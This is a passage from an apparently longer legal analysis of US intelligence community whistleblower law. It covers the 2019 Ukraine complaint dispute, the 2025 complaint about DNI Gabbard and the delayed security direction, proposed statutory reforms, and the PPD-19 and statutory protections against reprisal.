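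Engel replied on October 25 that the statute required the ICIG to determine only whether a complaint "appears credible" (Office of Legal Counsel, 2019). He said it gave neither the ICIG nor the DNI the final word on whether a complaint was an urgent concern, so each had to check that the law applied before acting under it. On the computer system, Engel noted that neither the complainant nor Atkinson had identified a rule against using it in this way, and that Maguire had testified that the matter was outside his authority. He denied that the opinion weakened protection against reprisal, because other laws forbid punishing an employee who reports a suspected violation of any federal law to the ICIG. He added that Atkinson had been free to tell the committees about the disagreement, and that doing so had led to the release of the complaint.

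### Who was right on the text of 2019

OLC had the better reading of "intelligence activity" as it applied to the call. The intelligence community's work against election interference is an intelligence activity, but the complainant did not allege that anyone had funded, managed or carried out that work badly. Atkinson's reading would also have been hard to limit, because the intelligence agencies follow almost every foreign threat. Almost any official's improper dealings with a foreign government could have become an urgent concern.

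But OLC made the question look easier than it was. Its point that the President is outside the intelligence community settles little, because the definition depended on what a problem related to, not who caused it. "Relating to" is a broad phrase, and it could fairly cover the effect on intelligence officers' work when a President invites the kind of interference they are supposed to detect and report to him. Engel gave examples of outsiders whose conduct would count, but he did not explain why inviting interference would affect the agencies less than fraud would.

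The allegation about the computer system fitted the definition of an urgent concern better than the call did. OLC could reasonably leave it out of the September opinion, since Atkinson had not relied on it. But Maguire testified that the system was not his responsibility, which was a serious obstacle to treating the allegation as an urgent concern, because the statute as it read in 2019 required the activity to be within the DNI's authority.

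The inspectors general had the stronger case on who should decide. Engel was right that the statute's words gave the ICIG only the finding on credibility, and the council overstated its case in treating the rest as obvious. But the statute gave the DNI no finding to make, only seven days to forward a complaint and the right to attach comments. Coogle notes that Robert Litt, a former general counsel of the DNI's office, suggested at the time that a DNI who disagreed could say so in the comments and still inform Congress. Under OLC's reading, whenever the two officials disagreed, the one who wanted to withhold the complaint would win. That is hard to reconcile with a procedure that Congress created to get complaints past agency heads.

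Coogle goes further and argues that the question was not for the DNI or OLC to answer. She argues in part that Congress allowed the DNI to interfere with the ICIG in only one way, by stopping an investigation to protect vital national security interests. But that power does not cover forwarding complaints, so it supports her argument less than she suggests.

Engel was right that Atkinson's notice had worked, but that is not very reassuring. The notice contained no details, and Congress got the complaint after newspapers had reported its subject and the House, which the President's opponents controlled, had opened an impeachment inquiry.

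### The case against the evidence

Republicans also attacked the complaint's factual basis. On September 30, 2019, House Republicans McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019) wrote to Atkinson about a form his office had used since May 2018 and had recently replaced. The form told employees that the ICIG needed reliable first-hand information to find a complaint credible. In October, three Republican senators complained that Atkinson had not answered most of their questions, according to the River Cities' Reader's *Inspector general response failed to answer most questions posed* (2019).

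The fullest version of the criticism came on April 13, 2026, when DNI Tulsi Gabbard released records from Atkinson's review and transcripts of his closed-door testimony to the House committee. ODNI's accompanying statement, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026), accuses Atkinson of helping to manufacture a conspiracy. Some of its factual points are serious whether or not that charge is true.

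Atkinson's team interviewed four people: the complainant, a friend who had been one of the complainant's sources, and two character references who knew nothing first-hand about the call. The complainant had written on a form that they had no direct knowledge of the President's private communications. The friend told investigators that they had to "read between the lines" and would not have reached the complainant's conclusions from the transcript alone. That is weak support for the claim that Trump was offering a trade. But if the friend had read the transcript before the interview, as this seems to imply, Atkinson had better evidence than hearsay of what Trump said.

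The statute did not require first-hand knowledge, regardless of what the old form said. A group of former intelligence inspectors general made this point in a letter, *Former Intelligence Community Inspectors General*, published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. A first-hand requirement would also work badly in secret programs, where someone who sees signs of abuse may not have access to the meeting or file that would prove it. The former inspectors general added that Atkinson had independently corroborated the complaint, but the 2026 release makes that corroboration look weaker than they implied.

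Atkinson's failure to ask for the record of the call is harder to defend. He knew from the start that it existed, and it was the best evidence of what Trump had said. The ICIG's legal right of access covers the intelligence community, and the White House held the record, so it might well have refused him or kept him waiting past the 14 days. He could still have asked, and told Maguire and the committees if the White House said no.

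The complainant had also spoken to Democratic staff of the House intelligence committee before filing. When investigators asked who else knew about the disclosure, the complainant did not mention this conversation, and admitted it only in October 2019 after press reports. Gabbard's office calls the omission a lie. It counts against the complainant's candor, but Atkinson did not know about it in August and so could not have weighed it.

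Atkinson knew the complainant might be biased. The complainant was a registered Democrat who had worked with Biden on Ukraine, and Atkinson told Maguire in August that he had found "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in favor of a rival candidate. He later testified that he had never considered the complainant politically biased, which is hard to reconcile with what he had written.

These facts should be judged against Atkinson's task, which was to determine within 14 days whether the complaint "appears credible", a phrase the statute did not define. The test was meant to decide whether to pass an allegation to people who could investigate it. Gabbard's office quotes Atkinson's testimony that he had not investigated whether the alleged actions took place as if it were an admission of fault, but the procedure did not require him to investigate that. The Justice Department's decision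 not to pursue a campaign finance case also does not settle whether the complaint was an urgent concern, because the definition covered serious abuses as well as crimes.

The published record of the call also confirmed the central allegations. Trump asks Zelensky to look into the Bidens and a theory about Ukraine and the 2016 election, and to speak with Giuliani and Barr. He does not explicitly offer to release the aid in return, so people could still dispute his motive and whether he had applied pressure. Coogle writes that other sources confirmed the vast majority of the complaint's allegations within weeks. Given how well the complaint held up, it is fair to say that it appeared credible, even if Atkinson should have done more to test it.

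The 2026 statement wrongly claims that Atkinson then ignored OLC and sent the complaint to Congress. His September 9 notice disclosed only that a complaint existed and that Maguire was withholding it. The law required Atkinson to report such unresolved disagreements, and Maguire testified that he had supported the notice. Maguire sent the complaint to Congress after the White House released the record of the call. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

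### What Congress changed, and whether the complaint would go through today

Congress responded to the dispute in two steps. The intelligence authorization law for fiscal year 2022, as quoted by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal law, gives the inspector general who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether it is a matter of urgent concern. Congress remains free to form its own view, but neither the DNI nor OLC can make that determination.

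The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 widened the definition of an urgent concern by dropping the requirements that the problem involve classified information and an activity under the DNI's authority. The problem must now relate to an intelligence activity "of the Federal Government" that is a matter of national security. The change began in a Senate bill, and the House version had no similar provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2022). The Senate bill would also have let employees take a complaint to Congress whether or not an inspector general had found it urgent, but the current statutes do not include that right.

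| What stood in the way in 2019 | The law now | Effect on the same complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The DNI and OLC disputed that it was an urgent concern | The inspector general alone decides, within the executive branch | The DNI could not withhold it for this reason |
| The activity had to be within the DNI's authority | Any federal intelligence activity counts if it is a matter of national security | Helps the allegation about the computer system |
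| The problem had to relate to an "intelligence activity" | Unchanged | An ICIG could still find that the call does not qualify |
| The White House believed that executive privilege covered much of the complaint | Unchanged | The White House could still try to delay or block it |

If Atkinson received the complaint today and made the same finding, the DNI would have to forward it within seven days, whatever OLC thought of the definition. But an ICIG who agreed with OLC could stop it. Congress kept the words "intelligence activity" without defining them, so most of OLC's argument about diplomacy still works. The argument has lost some support because Engel based part of his reading of the phrase on the statute's reference to the DNI's authority, and Congress has since removed that reference. But he also relied on the National Security Act and Executive Order 12333, and the case for treating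 a phone call between presidents as an intelligence activity is no stronger than it was in 2019.

A complainant with the same information would now do better to start with the computer system. A system reserved for codeword intelligence plausibly serves an intelligence activity of the federal government, and it no longer matters that the White House runs it rather than the DNI. The complainant would still have to show that putting the transcript there was a serious abuse. The suspended aid would be harder to present as an urgent concern, because military assistance to an ally is not in itself an intelligence activity.

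Neither law dealt with executive privilege, which was Maguire's first concern. Coogle notes that the House committee that wrote the 1998 Act had conceded that a statute could not override privilege where it comes from the Constitution. Atkinson also allowed for privilege when he objected to Maguire's withholding the complaint for reasons "other than" a classification review or an appropriate claim of privilege. OLC decided the 2019 case on the statute, so it did not need to reach the constitutional question. Now that its statutory argument is no longer available, a White House that wanted to withhold a similar complaint would probably turn to privilege. Maguire testified that his own concern about privilege ended only when the White House published the record of the call.

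## When the subject of a complaint controls the next step: the 2025 complaint about the DNI

In May 2025 an intelligence employee made a complaint to the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) about Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Congress first saw it in February 2026. In 2019 the DNI at the time had held back a complaint that the ICIG found credible. The acting ICIG did not find the 2025 complaint credible, so the employee had to use the other branch of the procedure and approach the intelligence committees directly. To do that, the employee needed Gabbard to provide security direction, which means instructions on how to contact Congress without exposing secrets.

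### What the employee alleged

Christopher Fox, who became ICIG in October 2025, described the complaint in a letter to the committees dated February 2, 2026. The complainant's lawyers, from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, quote his summary in *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). According to the summary, the complainant alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's general counsel's office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. The Associated Press took that office to mean Gabbard's own lawyers, but Fox's summary refers only to the "responsible" agency.

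Most public information about the intelligence report comes from unnamed officials and the complainant's lawyer. Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* collects the press accounts, which Nextgov/FCW could not verify. According to these accounts, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted a phone call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to President Trump, and part of the call concerned Iran. According to The Guardian, Gabbard took a paper copy of the intelligence to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and told the NSA to send the details to her office instead of publishing a report for other agencies.

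Gabbard's office replied that everything she did was within her legal authority. If the press accounts are accurate, the first allegation is mainly about her motive. The complainant alleged that it was political. A DNI may limit who sees a sensitive report, and may have good reasons to. For example, people on an intercepted call can be wrong, or can lie because they suspect someone is listening.

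### From the complaint to the Gang of Eight

The employee filed in two stages, which is one reason accounts of the case give different dates. In mid-April 2025 the employee sent the ICIG a one-page narrative, leaving out compartmented information because they did not know who in the office would read it. Investigators then asked for the evidence, and the employee completed the submission on May 21, which the ICIG treats as the filing date.

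Tamara Johnson, the acting ICIG, finished her review on June 4, the last of the 14 days the law allowed. Her office told the complainant on June 6 that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that it could not determine whether they appeared credible. The complainant asked for security direction the same day, and Johnson's counsel passed the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel.

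On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson issued a second finding. She now concluded that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. Nobody told the complainant, whose lawyers learned of this finding from Fox's letter eight months later. Fox wrote that the finding had no legal effect on the complainant's right to go to the committees.

The later dates come from the lawyers' letters and from Fox's letter, which the Washington Examiner quotes at length in *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

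| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 onward | The ICIG's counsel asks Gabbard's lawyers about the direction at least once a month |
| October 17, 2025 | Fox's staff brief him on the complaint, the day after he takes office |
| November 21, 2025 | The complainant's lawyers write to Gabbard, through the ICIG, to repeat the request |
| December 4, 2025 | Fox raises the request with Gabbard in person |
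| January 30, 2026 | Gabbard gives final approval for the ICIG to take the complaint to Congress |
| February 2, 2026 | Fox writes to the committees, and delivery to the Gang of Eight begins |

Fox's office hand-delivered a heavily redacted copy of the complaint to the Gang of Eight, who had to return it after reading it and could not take notes. Warner and Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, say it arrived on February 2, but Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reported that the group got access on February 3.

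### How long the delay lasted, and why

The delay was a little over eight months by Fox's dates, from May 21 to February 2. Warner and Himes wrote that the employee had filed "over nine months earlier in May 2025". That is too long for a May filing, but it fits the narrative the employee sent in April. Gabbard's office had the request for security direction for just under eight months before the complaint reached anyone in Congress.

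*Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reports that Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, denied any delay and said the number of classified details had made the review much harder. Fox acknowledged a delay and attributed it to the complexity of the classification, the government shutdown in October, and the change of inspector general. The shutdown and the change of inspector general cannot explain why nothing arrived between June and September.

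Gabbard said she had not known about the request. She told Fox on December 4 that her former acting general counsel had never mentioned it. She later wrote that she had known of the complaint since June but thought the matter had ended when Johnson found it not credible. She may not have known about the request, since the monthly inquiries went to her lawyers and the November letter went through the ICIG. But Warner said the Gang of Eight had spent six months negotiating with the DNI to see the complaint, which would mean that at least her office knew by August that Congress wanted it. Gabbard also wrote that she took "immediate action" once she learned of the request, but her final approval came eight weeks after the December meeting.

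Either way, the complainant had to wait. The law has no provision for anyone else to give the direction if the DNI is unaware of an employee's request or does not want to answer it.

The material did need unusual care. Fox called the intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern complaint. The office had hand-carried only one earlier complaint to Congress, in 2020. The agency that produced the report would normally have briefed the Gang of Eight on it only orally.

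Jack Dever, Gabbard's general counsel, blamed the complainant for this problem. He wrote to the lawyers that their client had taken the "unprecedented step" of putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The lawyers replied that the form contained no compartmented information, and that the ICIG's investigators had asked for the evidence and explained where and how to submit it. If the lawyers are right, other employees could face the same problem, because an inspector general can rarely judge whether a complaint is credible without seeing the evidence, but the evidence may make the complaint too secret to send to Congress by ordinary means.

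### What the law required of Gabbard

*Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reports that Warner at first argued that the law gave Gabbard's office 21 days to send the complaint. That would have made it due on June 11, 2025. But the 21 days combine the ICIG's 14 days with the DNI's seven, and the ICIG's office applies the DNI's seven days only to complaints it has found credible. Warner's argument depends on a more literal reading of the statute, under which the DNI must forward a complaint whether or not the ICIG finds it credible.

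Warner and Himes made a stronger argument in a February 24 letter to Gabbard, published by Senator Warner's office (2026). They wrote that the DNI must give a complainant security direction even when the ICIG does not find the complaint credible, and that Gabbard still had not done so. The statute is less explicit than they suggested, because it requires the employee to obtain the direction but does not expressly require the DNI to provide it. Still, the employee's right to approach the committees would mean little if a DNI could block it by never replying.

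Gabbard's office had already answered the complainant's lawyers in a February 7 letter from Dever, which said that the law "does not provide a timeline" for security direction. The lawyers conceded that this might be technically correct. Dever also argued that delivering the complaint to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the duty to notify Congress. In Dever's view, the complainant could still tell Congress only that the complaint existed.

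This confuses two rights. An employee needs no permission to tell the committees that a complaint exists, but the right to give them the complaint itself depends on security direction. Whistleblower Aid quotes the statutory language granting that second right. Delivery to the Gang of Eight is a poor substitute because only four of its members lead the intelligence committees, and reading a redacted document does not let members question the person who wrote it.

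The lawyers also overstated their case when they argued that nothing in the statute lets a DNI use classification or executive privilege to keep their client from giving Congress the whole complaint. The DNI may direct the employee to follow "appropriate security practices". For a report this sensitive, that could reasonably mean a secure room and only a few listeners, but it would not justify withholding direction altogether.

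### The warning to the complainant's lawyer

Andrew Bakaj, the complainant's lawyer, had also represented the employee who reported Trump's call with Ukraine. On February 3, 2026, he wrote in Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026) that he would approach the committees on February 9 and offer an unclassified briefing unless security direction arrived by February 6. He noted that he was eligible for top secret access and asked Gabbard's office to let him see the material.

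Dever's reply reached Bakaj at 9:01 a.m. on February 9. According to the Associated Press, it warned that prosecutors could charge him or his client if either revealed classified information while briefing the committees. Dever's office wrote that the complaint's classification increased the risk that one of them "inadvertently or otherwise breaks the law". It added that Bakaj might have other ways to appear before Congress, but that this was not one of them.

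The risk was real, because a lawyer who has not seen the secret material may not recognize which details he has to leave out. But security direction is supposed to reduce this risk, and Bakaj's client had been asking for it since June. Bakaj told the committees that day, in Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), that he was still trying to get it and would welcome their help.

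Two days later he and his co-counsel, Mark Zaid, gave Gabbard's office until February 13 and threatened to sue if it missed the deadline. The suit would have been hard to win, because the statute bars courts from reviewing any action the DNI takes under the procedure. They could have argued that the bar does not cover a failure to act, but federal administrative law usually treats a failure to act as a kind of action.

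### The underlying intelligence report

After reading the redacted complaint, members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind it. According to Warner and Himes, Gabbard's office replied that the intelligence community could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". Gabbard had written earlier in February that the ICIG had shared both the complaint and the "referenced intelligence" with the relevant members. She may have meant a redacted version.

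Warner and Himes called the refusal unprecedented for this type of report. They argued that executive privilege typically protects discussions among the President and his senior advisers. They mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that the foreigners on the call had been discussing Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. They could not confirm this, but argued that privilege would not apply even if it were true, because Kushner was not a senior official in the administration. They asked Gabbard whether Trump himself had asserted the privilege and, if not, who had.

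If the press accounts are right, the claim of privilege looks weak. A conversation between two foreigners is not advice to the President, even if it concerns someone close to him. Privilege might cover what Gabbard and Wiles said to each other about the intelligence, but the members had asked for the report. The administration used privilege in 2026 to withhold the main piece of evidence, whereas a similar concern about privilege in 2019 ended when the White House published its record of the Ukraine call.

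That made the complaint hard to assess. Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the Republicans who chaired the two committees, concluded that it was not credible. Cotton thought it was another attempt by the President's critics to undermine policies they disliked, and Crawford called the media coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard. The inspectors general's findings partly supported the chairmen. Johnson and Fox both found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but neither had been able to assess the second. Bakaj argued that nobody could fairly reach Cotton's conclusion from such a heavily redacted copy. As chairmen, Cotton and Crawford had the best chance of getting their committees to demand the report, but they saw little reason to continue.

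### The DNI's influence over the inspector general

The DNI can also influence the ICIG before the question of security direction arises. On May 9, 2025, between the employee's first narrative and the completed complaint, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office. According to the Washington Post, he continued to report to Gabbard. Her press secretary described him as part of a transition team and said he had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" among Johnson's staff.

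Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, objected to the arrangement, arguing in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* that people with evident political loyalties should not work in an inspector general's office. None of the published letters suggests that Kirk handled the complaint. Even so, his presence would hardly have reassured an employee who had left secrets out of a first narrative for fear of who might read it.

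Greenblatt was also concerned about Fox, who had been a senior adviser to Gabbard only months before he became ICIG. Fox's record in this case is mixed. He asked for the security direction, personally raised it with Gabbard and followed Johnson's ruling that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true, even though he disagreed with the ruling. Gabbard's office then released his letter stating that disagreement.

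The DNI's strongest formal power over the ICIG, under 50 U.S.C. 3033(f), is to stop an investigation. Nothing in the published correspondence indicates that Gabbard used it. If she had, she would have had to explain her reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. A DNI can leave a request for security direction unanswered without explaining why to anyone, so a DNI who wants to keep a complaint quiet has little reason to use the formal power.

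The ICIG's office has also moved from a leased building into five smaller offices in the DNI's facilities, according to its 2026 report. The office lists lower costs and easier access for whistleblowers as benefits. Access may be easier for most whistleblowers, but an employee with a complaint about the DNI might prefer to meet somewhere else.

### If the inspector general finds a complaint "not urgent"

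Fox told the committees that if he received a similar complaint now, he "would likely determine that the allegations do not meet the statutory definition" of an urgent concern. The Associated Press took this to mean that the complaint would never have gone to lawmakers. Whether that is true depends on a question neither Congress nor a court has settled.

DeVine, writing for the Congressional Research Service, thinks employees may still go to the committees after a finding of "not urgent", but the ICIG's flowchart shows the process ending with that finding. In 2019, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) argued that every step of the procedure depends on the complaint actually being an urgent concern, which gave the flowchart's approach a legal basis.

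After the Ukraine dispute, Congress gave the ICIG "sole authority" over what counts as an urgent concern, which makes DeVine's reading harder to defend. That authority applies to the whole statutory paragraph that sets out the procedure, including the employee's right to go to the committees. Congress also dropped the Senate proposal that would have settled the question in employees' favor. Earlier DNIs chose to send the committees complaints that the ICIG had found not urgent, but a DNI who is the subject of a complaint has an obvious reason not to.

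An employee who relied on DeVine's reading would also be taking a serious risk, because the executive branch could disagree and treat the conversation with the committee as an unauthorized disclosure.

Fox's published reasoning makes this more worrying. On the first allegation, he argued that the employee had no reasonable way of knowing why so few people received the report, and had offered only speculation. That is a fair reason to doubt the allegation, but it has little bearing on whether it describes an urgent concern. A DNI who suppressed an intelligence report for political reasons would seem to have seriously abused the running of an intelligence activity, as Johnson's ruling implied. Fox may have had other reasons, since the public version of his letter contains redactions. But if he would have found the complaint not urgent because its evidence was weak, the complainant would have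 lost the route that the law keeps open for complaints with weak evidence.

### The proposed seven-day limit

In May 2026 the Senate intelligence committee proposed a deadline for security direction in section 306 of S. 4615, its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Cotton, the committee's chairman, who had dismissed the complaint three months earlier, reported the bill to the Senate.

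At present an employee may contact the committees only after obtaining and following the DNI's direction. Section 306 would remove this requirement if the DNI had not given the direction within seven calendar days after the employee submitted the statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) summarizes this as a duty on inspectors general to provide guidance within seven days, but the bill itself creates no such duty.

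If this had been the law in 2025, the complainant could have gone to the committees without direction as early as June 14, almost eight months before the Gang of Eight saw anything. Gabbard's office would also have had a strong reason to answer, because if it didn't, it would have lost any control over how the complainant contacted the committees.

The proposal has several gaps. It covers complaints made through the ICIG or the CIA's inspector general but does not amend the statute for the Defense Department's and the FBI's routes, so an NSA analyst would have to choose the ICIG to benefit. A DNI could also meet the deadline with a direction so restrictive that it was useless. The Senate committee's 2021 bill would have let employees go ahead if the direction was inadequate, but section 306 applies only if there is none. The proposal also would not help an employee if an ICIG's finding of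 "not urgent" closes the route.

Even an employee who benefited from the new rule would need a secure place to talk and listeners with permission to hear the material, and would have to find both without the DNI's help. An employee with a report as sensitive as the one in 2025 might reasonably decide not to try.

The bill went onto the Senate calendar on May 20, 2026, and the committee published its report on August 5. Neither step made section 306 law. Unless Congress enacts it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

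### A new DNI and a new Congress

Gabbard announced her resignation in late May 2026, citing family matters. Her letter gave June 30 as the effective date, according to Xinhua's *Trump taps former SEC chairman Jay Clayton as new director of national* (2026). But Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, replaced her as acting DNI on June 19, according to Reed's *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications* (2026). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as her permanent successor on July 28, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). Whoever is DNI has the power to give the complainant security direction, so Clayton could do so if nobody had before he took office.

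Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Himes will become chairman of the House intelligence committee in January 2027. The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026) reports that his planned investigations will cover what he called retaliatory firings, whether analysts have censored themselves to avoid retaliation, the administration's relationships with intelligence contractors, and covert efforts overseas. The article does not mention the 2025 complaint, but Himes said in February 2026 that he would continue to pursue it. As chairman he will have much more power to demand the intelligence report and to invite the complainant to testify, though the administration could again refuse to hand over the report by claiming executive privilege.

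## What the law forbids an employer to do, and whom it covers

Losing a job or a security clearance can end a career in intelligence, so an employee who reports wrongdoing needs protection for both. President Obama issued the first detailed bans on reprisal in October 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), and Congress enacted similar bans in 2014. The statutes now protect more kinds of report than the directive does, but they are inconsistent about reports employees make directly to Congress.

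### The two bans in PPD-19

Obama issued the directive *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012) because Congress had still not extended the Whistleblower Protection Act to intelligence staff, according to *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012). Part A of the directive, which covers jobs, forbids officials with power over personnel decisions to punish an intelligence employee for a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing to a recipient the directive names. Threats count as reprisal, and so does a failure to act, such as withholding a promotion.

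The forbidden "personnel actions" include dismissal, demotion, transfer, a poor performance review, and decisions about pay or about training that leads to promotion. The directive also lists orders to undergo psychiatric testing and any other significant change in duties or working conditions.

Part A applies to the CIA, the NSA, four other named agencies, and any other unit that a President has classed as mainly doing foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes these same bodies, plus the FBI.

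Part B is about clearances and covers far more people. It binds officials in every executive branch agency, so it also protects a cleared engineer at the Energy Department. It forbids reprisal through a person's "eligibility for access to classified information", which the directive defines to include the need to know. The ban therefore appears to cover removing a whistleblower from a compartment without revoking the clearance. If it didn't, an agency could take away all the work of an officer assigned to a single compartment and leave the clearance in place.

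*Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide for federal staff, calls it "unlawful" to retaliate against employees through their security clearances. But PPD-19 ends with a disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable in court, so employees have to rely on inspectors general and agency heads to apply it.

### Which reports count

PPD-19 protects a report to any of these recipients:

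- a supervisor in the employee's direct chain of command, up to the head of the agency;
- the inspector general of the agency or of the intelligence element;
- the DNI;
- the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG);
- a person whom one of these officials has designated to receive such reports.

Agency lawyers, privacy officers and security officers are not on the list unless someone has designated them. An NSA analyst who suspects a surveillance program is illegal might sensibly ask an agency lawyer first, but the directive might not protect that conversation.

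The employee must disclose information that the employee "reasonably believes evidences" one of the following:

- a breach of any law, rule or regulation;
- gross mismanagement;
- gross waste of public money;
- abuse of authority;
- a danger to public health or safety that is "substantial and specific".

A reasonable belief can be wrong. If the analyst reported the program and then learned that a court had secretly approved it, the report would still qualify for protection, as long as the analyst had good grounds for suspicion when making it.

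This test is much easier to meet than the definition of an urgent concern. A rule violation need not be serious or flagrant, and the problem need not relate to an intelligence activity. An employee whose complaint is not an urgent concern can still be protected from reprisal, as the Office of Legal Counsel argued about the Ukraine complainant in 2019.

An agency could still argue under this test that a belief was unreasonable because it rested on speculation, a criticism the ICIG made of the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. PPD-19 separately protects communications that follow the procedure of the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA), without mentioning reasonable belief. But that procedure is for urgent concerns, so an agency could reply that the complaint was not an urgent concern.

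The directive also protects people who file a reprisal claim, lawfully take part in someone else's, or cooperate with an inspector general. They lose that protection if they unlawfully disclose classified information in the process.

### What Congress put into statute

The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014 turned Part A into 50 U.S.C. 3234 and Part B into 50 U.S.C. 3341(j). The U.S. Code has the current wording for jobs under *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* and for clearances under *War and National Defense*.

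The most important addition in 2014 was that the job statute names the intelligence committees and their individual members as recipients of protected reports. PPD-19, by contrast, protects a report to Congress only if the employee uses the ICWPA route. The job statute also protected civilian employees who reported "mismanagement", even if it was not "gross". Congress dropped the "gross" requirement for clearances in 2022.

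The 2014 law protected a report to the head of the agency but, unlike the directive, did not mention lower supervisors, who are often the first people an employee tells. Congress added them in March 2022, along with supervisors outside the employee's chain of command who are responsible for the subject of the report.

| Recipient | PPD-19 | Job statute | Clearance statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head or DNI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
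| Supervisor in the direct chain of command | Yes | Since 2022 | Since 2022 |
| Supervisor elsewhere in the agency who is responsible for the subject | No | Since 2022 | Since 2022 |
| The agency's inspector general or the ICIG | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager at a contractor, for the contractor's own staff | No | Expressly since December 2022 | Not expressly |
| Intelligence committee or one of its members | Only through the ICWPA route | Yes, if the disclosure is "lawful" | Only the ICWPA route is listed |
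| Other members of Congress, the press or the public | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Both statutes now also rule out several grounds for denying protection. A report still counts if the employee made it orally, made it off duty, repeated something already disclosed, or waited a long time. It counts even if the supervisor who heard it took part in the suspected abuse. Since 2022 it also clearly counts if reporting problems is part of the employee's normal duties. That change helps auditors and compliance officers most, because most of what they report comes up in their work.

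In December 2024 Congress made clear that the job statute covers reports to an intelligence element's inspector general as well as to the employing agency's inspector general. Before then, it was not entirely clear that the statute covered an NSA analyst's report to the NSA's own inspector general, because the analyst's "employing agency" could mean the Defense Department.

Congress's next intelligence law, part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), requires training for analysts on how to report bias or politicization in intelligence analysis, and refers to an Analytic Ombudsman who receives such reports. But it has no section on whistleblower protection, and it does not add the ombudsman to the list of people to whom disclosures are protected. An analyst who complains of political pressure would be safer if they also told an inspector general and identified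 the rule or abuse of authority involved.

### Going straight to an intelligence committee

Section 3234 protects "any lawful disclosure" to an intelligence committee or a member of one, if the employee reasonably believes that it shows wrongdoing. But the ICWPA requires the employee to go to an inspector general first and to get security direction before approaching a committee. Section 3234 does not define "lawful", so it is unclear whether someone who skips these steps has any protection.

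The executive branch has answered this question in its own favor. Intelligence Community Directive 120, the DNI's instructions for carrying out PPD-19, dates from March 2014. Its amended version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection* (2016), added the committees and their members to the list of recipients, but only for disclosures "consistent with the procedures" of the ICWPA and related statutes. Under that reading, the ban on reprisal would not have protected the 2025 complainant for going to a committee while waiting for security direction.

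The text of section 3234 gives employees a better argument than the directive suggests. It lists disclosures to the committees in one paragraph and disclosures that comply with the ICWPA in another. If every report to a committee had to follow the ICWPA, Congress would have had little reason to list the committees separately. A third paragraph, on grievances and testimony, excludes the unlawful disclosure of information that an executive order requires to stay classified, but the paragraph on the committees has no such exclusion.

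The opposing argument depends on the meaning of "lawful". Congress set out a procedure for taking complaints to the committees and has kept security direction as one of its conditions. An agency could argue that disclosing secrets without meeting that condition is unlawful, whoever receives them. In 2022 Congress added a provision that nothing in the bans authorizes withholding information from Congress or punishing an employee who "lawfully discloses" it. This doesn't settle the question, because it relies on the same disputed word.

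An employee with unclassified evidence has a fairly strong claim to job protection for going directly to a committee. An employee with classified evidence would be risking their career, because protection depends on a disputed reading of one word. The officials who handle reprisal claims also work under the DNI's directive, which uses the narrower reading.

The clearance statute is weaker still. It does not list the committees as recipients, although it protects disclosures that comply with the ICWPA. Like the jobs statute, it provides that nothing in the ban authorizes action against a clearance because of a lawful disclosure to Congress, but this does not forbid the action. An agency might concede that it could not dismiss the analyst for speaking to a committee, then take away the clearance that the job requires.

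A smaller problem comes from a cross-reference error in the clearance statute. The job statute protects employees who tell the committees that they have filed a complaint under any of the three versions of the ICWPA procedure. But for the version that covers the Defense Department and the FBI, the clearance statute cites an old subsection that contained only definitions, according to the Code's editorial notes. An NSA analyst who used that version would have to argue that Congress meant a different subsection.

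### What employees are told about their rights

Directive 120 says that intelligence personnel have a "responsibility to report" wrongdoing through protected disclosures. It tells agency heads to explain the protections when people start work and every year afterward. It also requires the standard nondisclosure agreement for compartmented information to reflect the protections in PPD-19.

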